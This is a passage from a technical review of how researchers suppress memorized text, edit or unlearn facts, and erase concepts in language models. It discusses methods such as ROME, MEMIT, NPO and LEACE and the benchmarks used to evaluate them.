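2. Find up to five layers whose outputs most favour that token, and the five neurons in each that contribute most. Discard any neuron whose output vector has little to do with the token.
3. Calculate the change to each remaining output vector that best lowers its score for "single" while leaving its scores for all other tokens alone.
4. Store the changed vectors in the model, then repeat at another token if the budget of changes allows.

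The third step can't be perfect, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than an output vector has numbers. Only a fraction c of the requested change takes effect, and c differs from token to token. The method asks for each neuron's support for the token to become opposition 20 times as strong. The support that remains is the original support multiplied by:

1 − 21c

If c is 0.2, the multiplier is −3.2, so the neuron now strongly suppresses the token. If c is 0.04, the multiplier is 0.16, and the neuron still slightly promotes the token. In a version that edited only one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a c of at least 0.2.

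The full method chooses the positions where an edit should have the most effect for its size. Hakimi and colleagues tried it on 634 passages that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model could recite. They counted a close match over 20 tokens as reciting, which is a shorter and looser standard than usual. With at most five changes per passage, greedy decoding recovered 14.5% of the passages, and 21 attempts with different decoding methods together recovered 24.5%. With at most 20 changes, the 21 attempts recovered 2.1%.

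The stronger edit did more damage. In other sentences where the model had correctly predicted one of the edited tokens, five changes made 19% of those predictions wrong, and 20 changes made 53% wrong. The five-change edits barely affected general benchmark scores when the original weights were restored after each passage. When the edits accumulated, accuracy on factual questions fell by 1.3 percentage points after 50 passages and by 15.3 points after 100. Average perplexity rose from about 17 to 69 after 100 passages, though it varied greatly with the order of the edits. The method is therefore poorly suited to removing a whole novel, which contains thousands of 20-token passages.

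Those factual questions tested general knowledge, so the answers can't show whether the model retained the information in the suppressed passages. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to have suppressed the passages, and their tests would not detect a paraphrase.

One reason that changing a few tokens can stop a recitation may be that recall is uneven within a passage. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the passage:

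signal at a token = log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference model)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is" easily, so its signal is near zero. Only the model trained on the number predicts the digits easily, so their signal is high. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. The researchers use the signal to build a detector that corrects the model's activations during generation, but only where the detector's response is strong. The weights don't change, so anyone who has them can run the model without the correction.

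### Pruning attention heads

Nobody can list every passage a large model might recite, so some researchers look for parts of the model that are needed for recitation but not for ordinary language. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, remove attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from earlier tokens. They give each head an on/off gate, freeze all the weights and train only the gates. The training objective penalizes every open gate and any increase in the loss on a benchmark of ordinary text, so heads that aren't needed for the benchmark end up switched off.

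In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning switched off 729 of 1,200 attention heads. The number of 32-token suffixes that the model could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on the benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 random heads reduced the number of recited suffixes to 330, but severely damaged the model, raising its perplexity to 147. Across three models and two benchmarks, pruning reduced recitation by 44–94%.

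Pruning seems to work by making the model less confident in its predictions of memorized text. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the raw score of the top token in memorized text exceeded the runner-up's by 8.79 on average, which makes the top token roughly 6,600 times as probable. After pruning, the average lead was 3.60, which makes it about 37 times as probable. In text the model had not memorized, the lead barely changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. A recitation ends at the first wrong token, so a small loss of confidence at every step can stop many recitations. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

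Selecting heads with different benchmarks produced different sets, yet removing either set reduced recitation. This suggests that recitation depends on many heads rather than a small group that a developer could cut out. The experiment tested general ability only through language prediction, not factual knowledge or reasoning, and the best results come from the same benchmark that was used to select the heads.

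### Editing by loss curvature

Merullo and colleagues did test these abilities separately. Their method is based on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move from their current values. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, small weight changes in certain directions sharply raise its loss on that passage, so the curvature for that passage is high.

A direction in a model's weights that matters only for one memorized text can have higher curvature than a widely used direction on that text, but lower curvature when averaged over many texts. In a model with 1,000 training texts, for example, one direction might handle grammar and have a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Another might matter only for one memorized poem, with a curvature of 100 for the poem and 0 for everything else, so its average is 0.1. Directions with low average curvature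 are therefore good candidates for removal, and finding them doesn't require a list of memorized passages.

The edit proceeds as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W to be edited, record the activations going in and the gradients of the loss coming back.
2. Find the main directions of the activations, vⱼ, each with a strength μⱼ, and the main directions of the gradients, uᵢ, each with a strength λᵢ.
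3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions, and estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢ × μⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

The researchers applied this to three of the 32 MLP layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, then measured how much of its original performance it retained:

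| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The curvature edit reduced exact recitation to 3.4% for ordinary memorized passages and 16.1% for historical quotations, compared with 60.0% for the quotations under BalancedSubnet. Perplexity rose to 22.84, slightly less than it did under BalancedSubnet. The edit therefore suppressed many more kinds of memorized text with a similar loss of general language ability. However, Merullo and colleagues needed examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

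The edit reduced the model's recitation far more than its recall of facts, so the two must rely on partly different components. They also share some components, since the edit removed some facts without targeting any. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed by only a few points. The average over texts would explain this, because a fact that few texts use looks much like a memorized passage. The near-perfect scores on questions with a supplied text suggest that the model could still read and use information but had more trouble retrieving it from its weights.

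One of the arithmetic errors was in a word problem about sheep. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized sums the way it memorizes sentences. Merullo and colleagues also consider it possible that exact calculation needs precise components that the model uses on few texts, in which case low average curvature doesn't always indicate memorization.

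They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface after further training. Their factual questions were also unrelated to the passages that the model stopped reciting. Finding out whether a model still knows the facts in a text it can't recite requires testing recitation and factual knowledge on the same text.

### Preventing recitation during training

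Developers can try to prevent a model from memorizing exact text during training. One technique, the goldfish loss, leaves a fraction of the tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads those tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them. The developers of Apertus, an open language model, used this technique.

Suppose training skips one token in ten, or five in a 50-token suffix. If the model gives each trained token a probability of 0.99 and each skipped token a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole suffix is 0.99⁴⁵ × 0.3⁵, or about 0.15%, compared with 60.5% if no tokens were skipped. Skipping tokens should affect the learning of facts less, because the model can learn a fact from other texts that state it in different words.

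The protection depends on skipping the same tokens in every copy. If a passage appears twice and the gaps fall in different places, the model can learn from each copy what was skipped in the other. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed an extreme case of this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, made as many as 2,000 copies of each and replaced different tokens with random ones in every copy. After fine-tuning on copies of a social media post with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original verbatim. These copies were built to produce that result, but the web contains many natural near-duplicates that differ in punctuation, spelling or line breaks.

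### Reciting text absent from the training data

Even a retrained baseline can sometimes reproduce a passage that was missing from its training data. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete about 150,000. After they deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, it could still complete up to 40% of them.

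Many of the surviving sequences came from templates. For example, a genealogy website has the question "Where did the Irish McSweeney family come from?" and repeats it for thousands of other surnames, so deleting one page leaves many others that a model can learn from. The researchers took a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data.

Deleting near-duplicates as well helps, but it removes much more training data. In their strictest version, Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. A model trained on the remaining data could complete only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. This filter discarded about 31% of the training data, whereas deleting only exact copies discarded 0.05%.

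Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to using such results to argue that recitation is poor evidence of memorization. In their view, a model that trained on a near-duplicate has in effect seen the text, and their comparison with unseen text would not count a merely predictable sequence as memorized. The suffixes in Liu's main experiments were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum. These are good reasons to keep treating long recitations as evidence about training data, but someone who wants a passage removed still has a problem, because the retrained model recites it.

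A model can recite passages from a famous book without training on the book itself, because other documents quote them. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still recite a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Models from several companies recite the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain well-known quotations that appear across the internet. A model retrained without the book file would probably still recite those passages. An unlearned model that recites nothing from *Beloved* would then differ from the retrained baseline, even though it does what the publisher asked.

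## Facts

A model that can no longer reproduce a passage may still answer questions about the facts in it. To remove those facts, researchers need a unit that doesn't depend on wording, and most use the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Mara Venn's sentence "My father sold flowers, badly, on the corner of Dock Street" gives the triple (Mara Venn, father's occupation, florist). Triples let testers count facts and write many differently worded questions about each one.

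Triples lose some of what a sentence states. This one drops "badly", and Dock Street needs a separate triple. Some relations have several correct objects, such as a person's three children, and no single triple shows that the list is complete. Other facts need an awkward custom relation, such as the number of seconds between a space shuttle's liftoff and its break-up. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a fact more loosely, as a proposition about two entities in a fixed order.

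The order within a triple matters because a model may be able to output a fact in only one direction. It may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One triple on a tester's list may therefore correspond to several associations in the model, and a removal method may change only one of them.

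### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the representation of the subject. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLP layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

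If k is the list of neuron activations in an MLP layer and the neurons' output vectors are the columns of a matrix W, the layer's output is Wk. Meng and colleagues treat this as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Wk is a value that carries information about it. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activations at the end of its name over several short texts.
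2. Find a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let D be the change to W, and let C be the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys the layer already uses, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. If d is one row of D, its total squared disturbance to the existing outputs is dCdᵀ. The row must also close its part of the gap between the old output Wk\* and the desired output v\*. The least disruptive row that does so is a multiple of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and scaling every row to close its gap gives:

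new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes it a matrix of rank one.

A toy layer with two neurons shows what C does. Its output is a pair of scores, one for "florist" and one for "baker". The layer already serves four people with the key (1, 0), all of them florists' children, and one person with the key (0, 1), about whom it holds neither occupation. C therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Venn's key is (1, 1), her current output is (1, 0), and an editor wants (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1). C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and dividing by 1.25 gives (0.2, 0.8). ROME thus makes 20% of the correction through the busy first neuron and 80% through the quiet second one. If it ignored C, it would split the correction equally:

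| Person | Key | Original output | Edit ignoring C | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Venn | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Four florists' children | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| One other person | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.8) |

After either edit, the layer gives "baker" as the occupation of Venn's father. Without C, its output for the other four fathers no longer distinguishes between florist and baker. With C, the output for those four stays correct, but the layer now wrongly gives "baker" for the father of the person with the unusual key as well.

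Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, so that a model could not pass by already knowing the answer. They checked how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, both for the original prompt and for rewordings. They also checked whether the true answer stayed ahead for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | New answer ahead | New answer ahead, reworded | Similar subjects correct |
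|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only tested method that did well in all three columns. These scores show that an edit works across wordings rather than only suppressing one sentence. But ROME works in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, so that requires a second edit.

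### From one fact to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between the old and desired outputs in a matrix R. MEMIT then minimizes the squared error on old and new facts together, which gives the change:

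D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a constant that the editor chooses. A larger constant protects the old facts more strongly. Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force any new fact to fit exactly. In the toy layer, with C₀ equal to C and only Venn's fact to change, her output would move from (1, 0) to about (0.44, 0.56), which favors "baker" only slightly. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it used layers 3 to 8.

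After 10,000 edits in a single batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, its accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

However, deletion requests usually arrive over time, and MEMIT does worse when it makes edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-J received up to 2,000 MEMIT edits one by one. Its answers about similar subjects steadily worsened, and it lost some of the earlier edits, though with ROME it lost almost three times as many. MEMIT remains a standard point of comparison, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate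 a fact before editing it.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually requires changing others, which researchers call ripple effects. If an edit changes Venn's father from a florist to a baker, then her brother's father was also a baker, and Venn is no longer the answer to "Which memoirist was a florist's daughter?" Her birthday should stay the same. The edit also leaves some questions without a right answer, such as whether the shop on Dock Street still existed.

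Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will invent plausible facts that are probably false. After they used ROME to insert the false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and, in another sample, that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both claims fit the new profession, but nothing in the edit supports them.

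*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes editing as changing a premise and checking its consequences. Unlearning a fact, by contrast, requires working backwards to find the premises from which the model could reconstruct it. For instance, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books are siblings may still know that Arthur and Molly are their parents.

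### Asking in more than one direction

TOFU has two weaknesses as a test of whether a fact is gone. Models learn its invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, so the facts are less entangled with the rest of the model's knowledge than real facts are. It also barely tests whether a model can work out a forgotten answer from other things it knows. A forget set of texts may not isolate the target facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) extends TOFU and a second dataset, in which the text about an invented person often contains both facts to remove and facts to keep.

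Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a stricter test called SUITE from real events that models learned about in ordinary training. It has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and testers ask about each fact in three ways:

| Type | Example | Used in training |
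|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Yes, in other wordings |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Yes, in other wordings |
| Indirect | How long into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? | No |

Every question has 15 variants, and the fact counts as known if any variant reveals the answer. The questions about what the model should retain cover 16 levels of distance from the topic. The closest are about the same entity, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. Others are about the Columbia disaster, and then more distant accidents and space missions. Separate questions have the same form as those about the facts to be forgotten ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") or reuse their words in another context, such as the depth of the Challenger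 Deep.

To see how much the training data matters, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model twice. The narrow training data contained only direct questions and nearby topics to retain, in the manner of an earlier benchmark. The other data came from SUITE's full training set. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still knew, so each fact is worth 4 points. "Any" includes indirect questions:

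| Method | Narrow: direct | Narrow: reverse | Narrow: any | SUITE: direct | SUITE: reverse | SUITE: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 96 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 92 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 96 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PDU is another method that suppresses the right answers while constraining damage to the rest of the model. After narrow training, NPO appeared to have removed 21 of the 25 facts when tested with direct questions, but the model still answered 23 correctly when the questions were reversed. Training on broader data fixed most of this without changing the algorithm.

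The reverse scores can be misleading, because the answer to every reverse question about a topic is the topic itself. A model could pass all 25 by never answering "Challenger", and a model trained on reverse questions would have learned to do this. Indirect questions are a fairer test, since no method used them in training. On direct and indirect questions combined, the model still knew 28% of the facts after NPO with the narrow data, and 12% with SUITE. After RMU, it still knew 80% with the narrow data and 68% with SUITE.

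RMU may fail on reverse and indirect questions because it reacts to the topic's name, which those questions don't contain. After the narrow training, the RMU model malfunctioned whenever a question contained "Challenger" with a capital C, even if the question was about the word's spelling, but not when the word was in lower case. This can't fully explain the failure, though, because SUITE's training data includes reverse questions and RMU still left 96% of the facts accessible through such questions.

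The narrow data also caused over-forgetting. The original model answered 44% of the closest retain questions, which were about the shuttle but not the disaster. After training on the narrow data, no method in the table scored above 16%, and three, including JensUn++, scored zero. Developers therefore have to specify which related facts the model should keep, such as the shuttle's first flight.

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." They took the wording from the original model's replies to questions about facts that don't exist. They sometimes start the model partway through the true answer so that it learns to break off and refuse. On retain questions, the model learns to match the original model's probabilities, and a scaling factor keeps either goal from dominating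 the other.

Unlearning all four topics in sequence reduced the share of facts that the Llama model knew in any form from 95% to 3%. Average accuracy on the retain questions dropped from 53.2% to 51.6%, and on those closest to the unlearned topics from 44.0% to 38.7%. The earlier version, JensUn, left 14% of the facts and produced gibberish in 77% of its answers to forget questions. For one question about Spears, two methods that only suppress the right answer replaced it with invented scandals.

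These are good results for hiding facts. Role-play prompts and questions in French or Spanish raised the share of known facts by at most 2 percentage points. JensUn++ also left the fewest accessible facts after some further training on the retain data. This is better evidence of removal than a refusal, but it still only tests how hard the facts are to bring back.

### Facts that follow from other facts

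Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a more demanding standard, under which a fact is deeply unlearned only if nobody could deduce it from the facts the model retains. They define this formally using the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is the smallest set that contains those facts and everything that follows from them by a given list of rules. Deep unlearning succeeds if the target fact is outside the deductive closure of the retained facts.

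Take a family in which Camila is married to Xavier and has two children, Wyatt and Nora. The fact to remove is that Camila's child is Wyatt. Suppose the model also knows five others:

- A: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- B: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- C: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- D: Nora's mother is Camila.
- E: Wyatt's sister is Nora.

Three of Wu and colleagues' rules allow the target to be deduced from other facts. A implies it directly. B and C together imply it because the rules treat a husband's child as the wife's child too. D and E together imply it because the rules treat sisters and brothers as having the same mother. A method must therefore remove the target, A, either B or C, and either D or E. This gives four possible sets of four facts to remove, each leaving two of the original six. Each set is minimal, meaning that putting back any one fact makes the target deducible again.

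Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. In this family, a method that removed the target, A and B would have a recall of 75% and an accuracy of 100%. It would still fail for the target, because anyone could deduce that fact from D and E.

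The dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. Researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on four models, from Phi-1.5 to Llama 3 8B, removing one fact at a time. The methods could remove the target fact itself without much damage. When used to unlearn it deeply, they either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20% of the facts that should have stayed. Larger models did better, possibly because they captured the relationships between facts better.

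Even with better algorithms, deep unlearning requires a model to forget more than the target fact. To hide who Camila's child is, the model must also forget something about Xavier or Nora, who may not have asked for this. A model retrained without the target examples could also fail to meet the standard, because it may be able to infer the fact from other documents.

Wang and colleagues try to remove the supporting facts whose loss does the least damage. Their method, DUMIC, prompts the model for facts connected to the target and also decodes related names from its middle layers, since its answers may omit facts it has stored. DUMIC keeps the chains of facts that support the target and finds the set of facts that breaks every chain with the least total damage, a problem known as a minimum cut. It measures the damage from losing a fact by the model's confidence in that fact. In Camila's family,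 if the model's confidence were 0.9 in B, 0.6 in C, 0.8 in D and 0.7 in E, the least damaging way to break the two longer chains would be to remove C and E. Wang and colleagues found that removing such supporting facts made forgetting substantially deeper than removing the target alone, with less damage than removing every supporting fact. The guarantee covers only the chains that the search finds.

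A model can also reason towards a fact without chaining other facts together. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of multi-step question. One kind requires chaining facts, such as asking on which continent a person held citizenship without mentioning the country. Another requires eliminating alternatives, and a third requires reasoning backwards from a false consequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unlearning method NPO removed 72% of the original accuracy on single-step questions, 61% on chains, 31% on elimination and 27% on backward reasoning. RMU, another method, removed only 22% on single-step questions but 81% on elimination.

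The hardest kind of question to suppress varied by method, so a tester can't treat any one kind as the worst case. Some of this variation may have little to do with the target facts. After one method, accuracy on backward reasoning rose by 44% relative to the original model, which suggests that unlearning changed how the model handled that form of question.

### Asking without the usual name

The name a question uses for a person or thing affects what a model can recall about it. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirect pages to collect alternative names for the subjects of 14,672 triples, and asked 13 models the same questions under different names. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. It also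 got a footballer's sport wrong under his full name, José García Castro, but right under his nickname, Pepillo II.

Changes in punctuation or accents seldom mattered. Aliases and abbreviations mattered much more, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. But the models didn't hold a separate set of facts for each name. How often an entity appeared in the training data under all its names helped predict accuracy, even after accounting for how common the particular name was. An unlearning test that uses only the standard name could therefore miss a fact that is still accessible under another name.

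The questions in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) don't name the person they are about. Each question describes a person as "the subject" and offers four further descriptions, one of which fits the same person. For example, a question might describe the founder of the Boring Company, and the correct option might describe an early backer of SolarCity. To answer, a model has to recognize Elon Musk from the first description and connect him to the second. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and a similar generation, so dates and pronouns don't reveal the answer.

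Questions about a person are harder to answer without the person's name, even for models that have unlearned nothing. On little-known actors, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% when the question included the name and 56.9% when it did not. For famous actors, the gap was less than 2 points. Maharjan and Liu attribute the gap to a dependence on names, though the unnamed version also adds a step where the model can make a mistake.

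They then tried to make two models with 8 billion parameters forget Musk, using 300 questions and answers that all named him. They tested the models only on unnamed questions that the original models had answered correctly, and did the same for other people whom the models should have remembered:

| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Musk's name in the reasoning | Correct about other people |
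|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning creates an "illusion of forgetting". The accuracy figures support this less strongly than they seem to. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of being right, a score of 64.9% would mean it knew roughly 53% of the answers. The original models scored 100% only because the researchers selected questions those models had already answered correctly, so some decline was likely on any repeat of the test. The fairest comparison is with questions about the other people, on which the Qwen models scored 5 to 18 points higher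 than on questions about Musk.

The Llama models were broken in general and hadn't selectively forgotten Musk. They also failed about half or more of the questions about other people, and their perplexity on general text rose from 4.7 to between 27 and 82.

It is also unclear how well Qwen had forgotten Musk when questions did name him. Maharjan and Liu scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent, the overlap fell only from 0.31 to 0.27. NPO cut it to 0.11, but overlap on questions the model should still have answered correctly fell almost as far, from 0.27 to 0.10. In a much milder NPO run, both scores already dropped to about 0.1, though the model still gave the correct answers about Musk nearly the same probability as before. The drop in overlap therefore seems to reflect a change in phrasing.

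The best evidence is in the written reasoning, because a model doesn't write "Elon Musk" by chance. Qwen wrote his name in about nine out of ten cases after every method. In one example it reasoned from the Boring Company to Musk, and from Musk to SolarCity. The training questions had all started with his name, so the model hadn't been trained to break the link from a description to the name. SUITE's results suggest that adding questions that ask for the name from a description would help.

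Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test on people from technology, tennis and film. For less famous people, the name no longer appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model still chose the right option 60% to 90% of the time. They infer that it had kept direct associations between facts about each person. If so, a filter that looks for the forbidden name would not detect them. For a famous actor, by contrast, the model wrote the name in 77% of cases but chose the right option in only 37%, not far above chance.

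### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer can mean that the fact isn't in the weights, or that the question didn't elicit it. Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in 13 ordinary models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it or usually answered a direct question placed after the text. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four of their ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse.

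By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 26–34% of them without step-by-step reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly with facts the models had already encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't otherwise recall, but no more than 20% of the facts that weren't encoded.

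The models again did worse on reverse questions. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% in reverse. When the models only had to pick the answer from a list, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. They could recognize a link that they couldn't produce, which suggests that the reversal curse is at least partly a failure of recall. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, whereas Nishida and colleagues found that changing the subject's name did.

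The test for encoding has limits. A model might guess the fact from clues in the article, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. The test also resembles a test of recitation, so a model that had unlearned the article's exact wording might fail it and still encode the fact. The test is useful as an additional check on unlearning, because if a model fails every question about a fact but completes the original article correctly, the fact is still in the weights.

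To remove a fact from a model, a developer would ideally change the weights that hold it, but nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They continued training OLMo models on the personal details of invented people, and let the data about each group of people change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods and scored how well the largest or most relevant changes matched the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

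For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, no ordinary method was much better than chance at finding the right weights. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed the addresses almost as well as any method tested but scored 0.515 for location. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, also missed the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that editing where a fact seems to be located doesn't make the edit work better. ROME's success therefore shows that an editing method can write a new fact into a middle layer, but not that the old fact was stored there.

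The researchers also tried plain gradient difference restricted to the correct weights. It scored 0.915 for location, removed the addresses and largely preserved the rest. They then trained all the unlearned models a little further on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. AlphaEdit leaked a large share of the addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method restricted to the correct weights leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted leakage equally well despite targeting the correct weights poorly, so precise targeting may not always be necessary. The experiment also confined each fact to a small set of weights by design, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts may be spread much more widely in ordinary models.

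## Concepts

Methods for removing single facts require a list of the facts, but many requests name only a concept, such as gender, Harry Potter or furniture. Researchers use the word "concept" in two ways. People who study a model's internal states usually mean a property that a classifier can detect in those states, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a biography describes a woman. People who work on unlearning usually mean a body of knowledge about a subject. There is an exact mathematical theory for erasing a property, but work on erasing a subject is only experimental, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what belongs to the subject.

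### Erasing a property from internal states

Suppose a model represents each word of a text as a list of numbers, x, and each word has a label, z, which is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. A linear classifier predicts z from a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", counts the noun-verb distinction as erased when no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best guess that ignores x. This must hold for every convex loss, including the log loss used to train language models.

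The central theorem is that this happens exactly when the covariance between z and every number in x is zero. Zero covariance is the same as nouns and verbs having the same average x, because:

Cov(xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) × (average xᵢ among nouns − average xᵢ among all words)

The proof starts with the case where nouns and verbs have the same average x. A linear classifier's average prediction for each group is its prediction at the group's average x, so both groups have the same average prediction. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at its average prediction. The classifier therefore can't beat a constant guess equal to that prediction. If the averages differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference to the best constant guess gives a classifier with a lower log loss.

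Many edits to x would make the covariance zero. Among those that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE picks the one that moves x least, measured by the mean squared distance:

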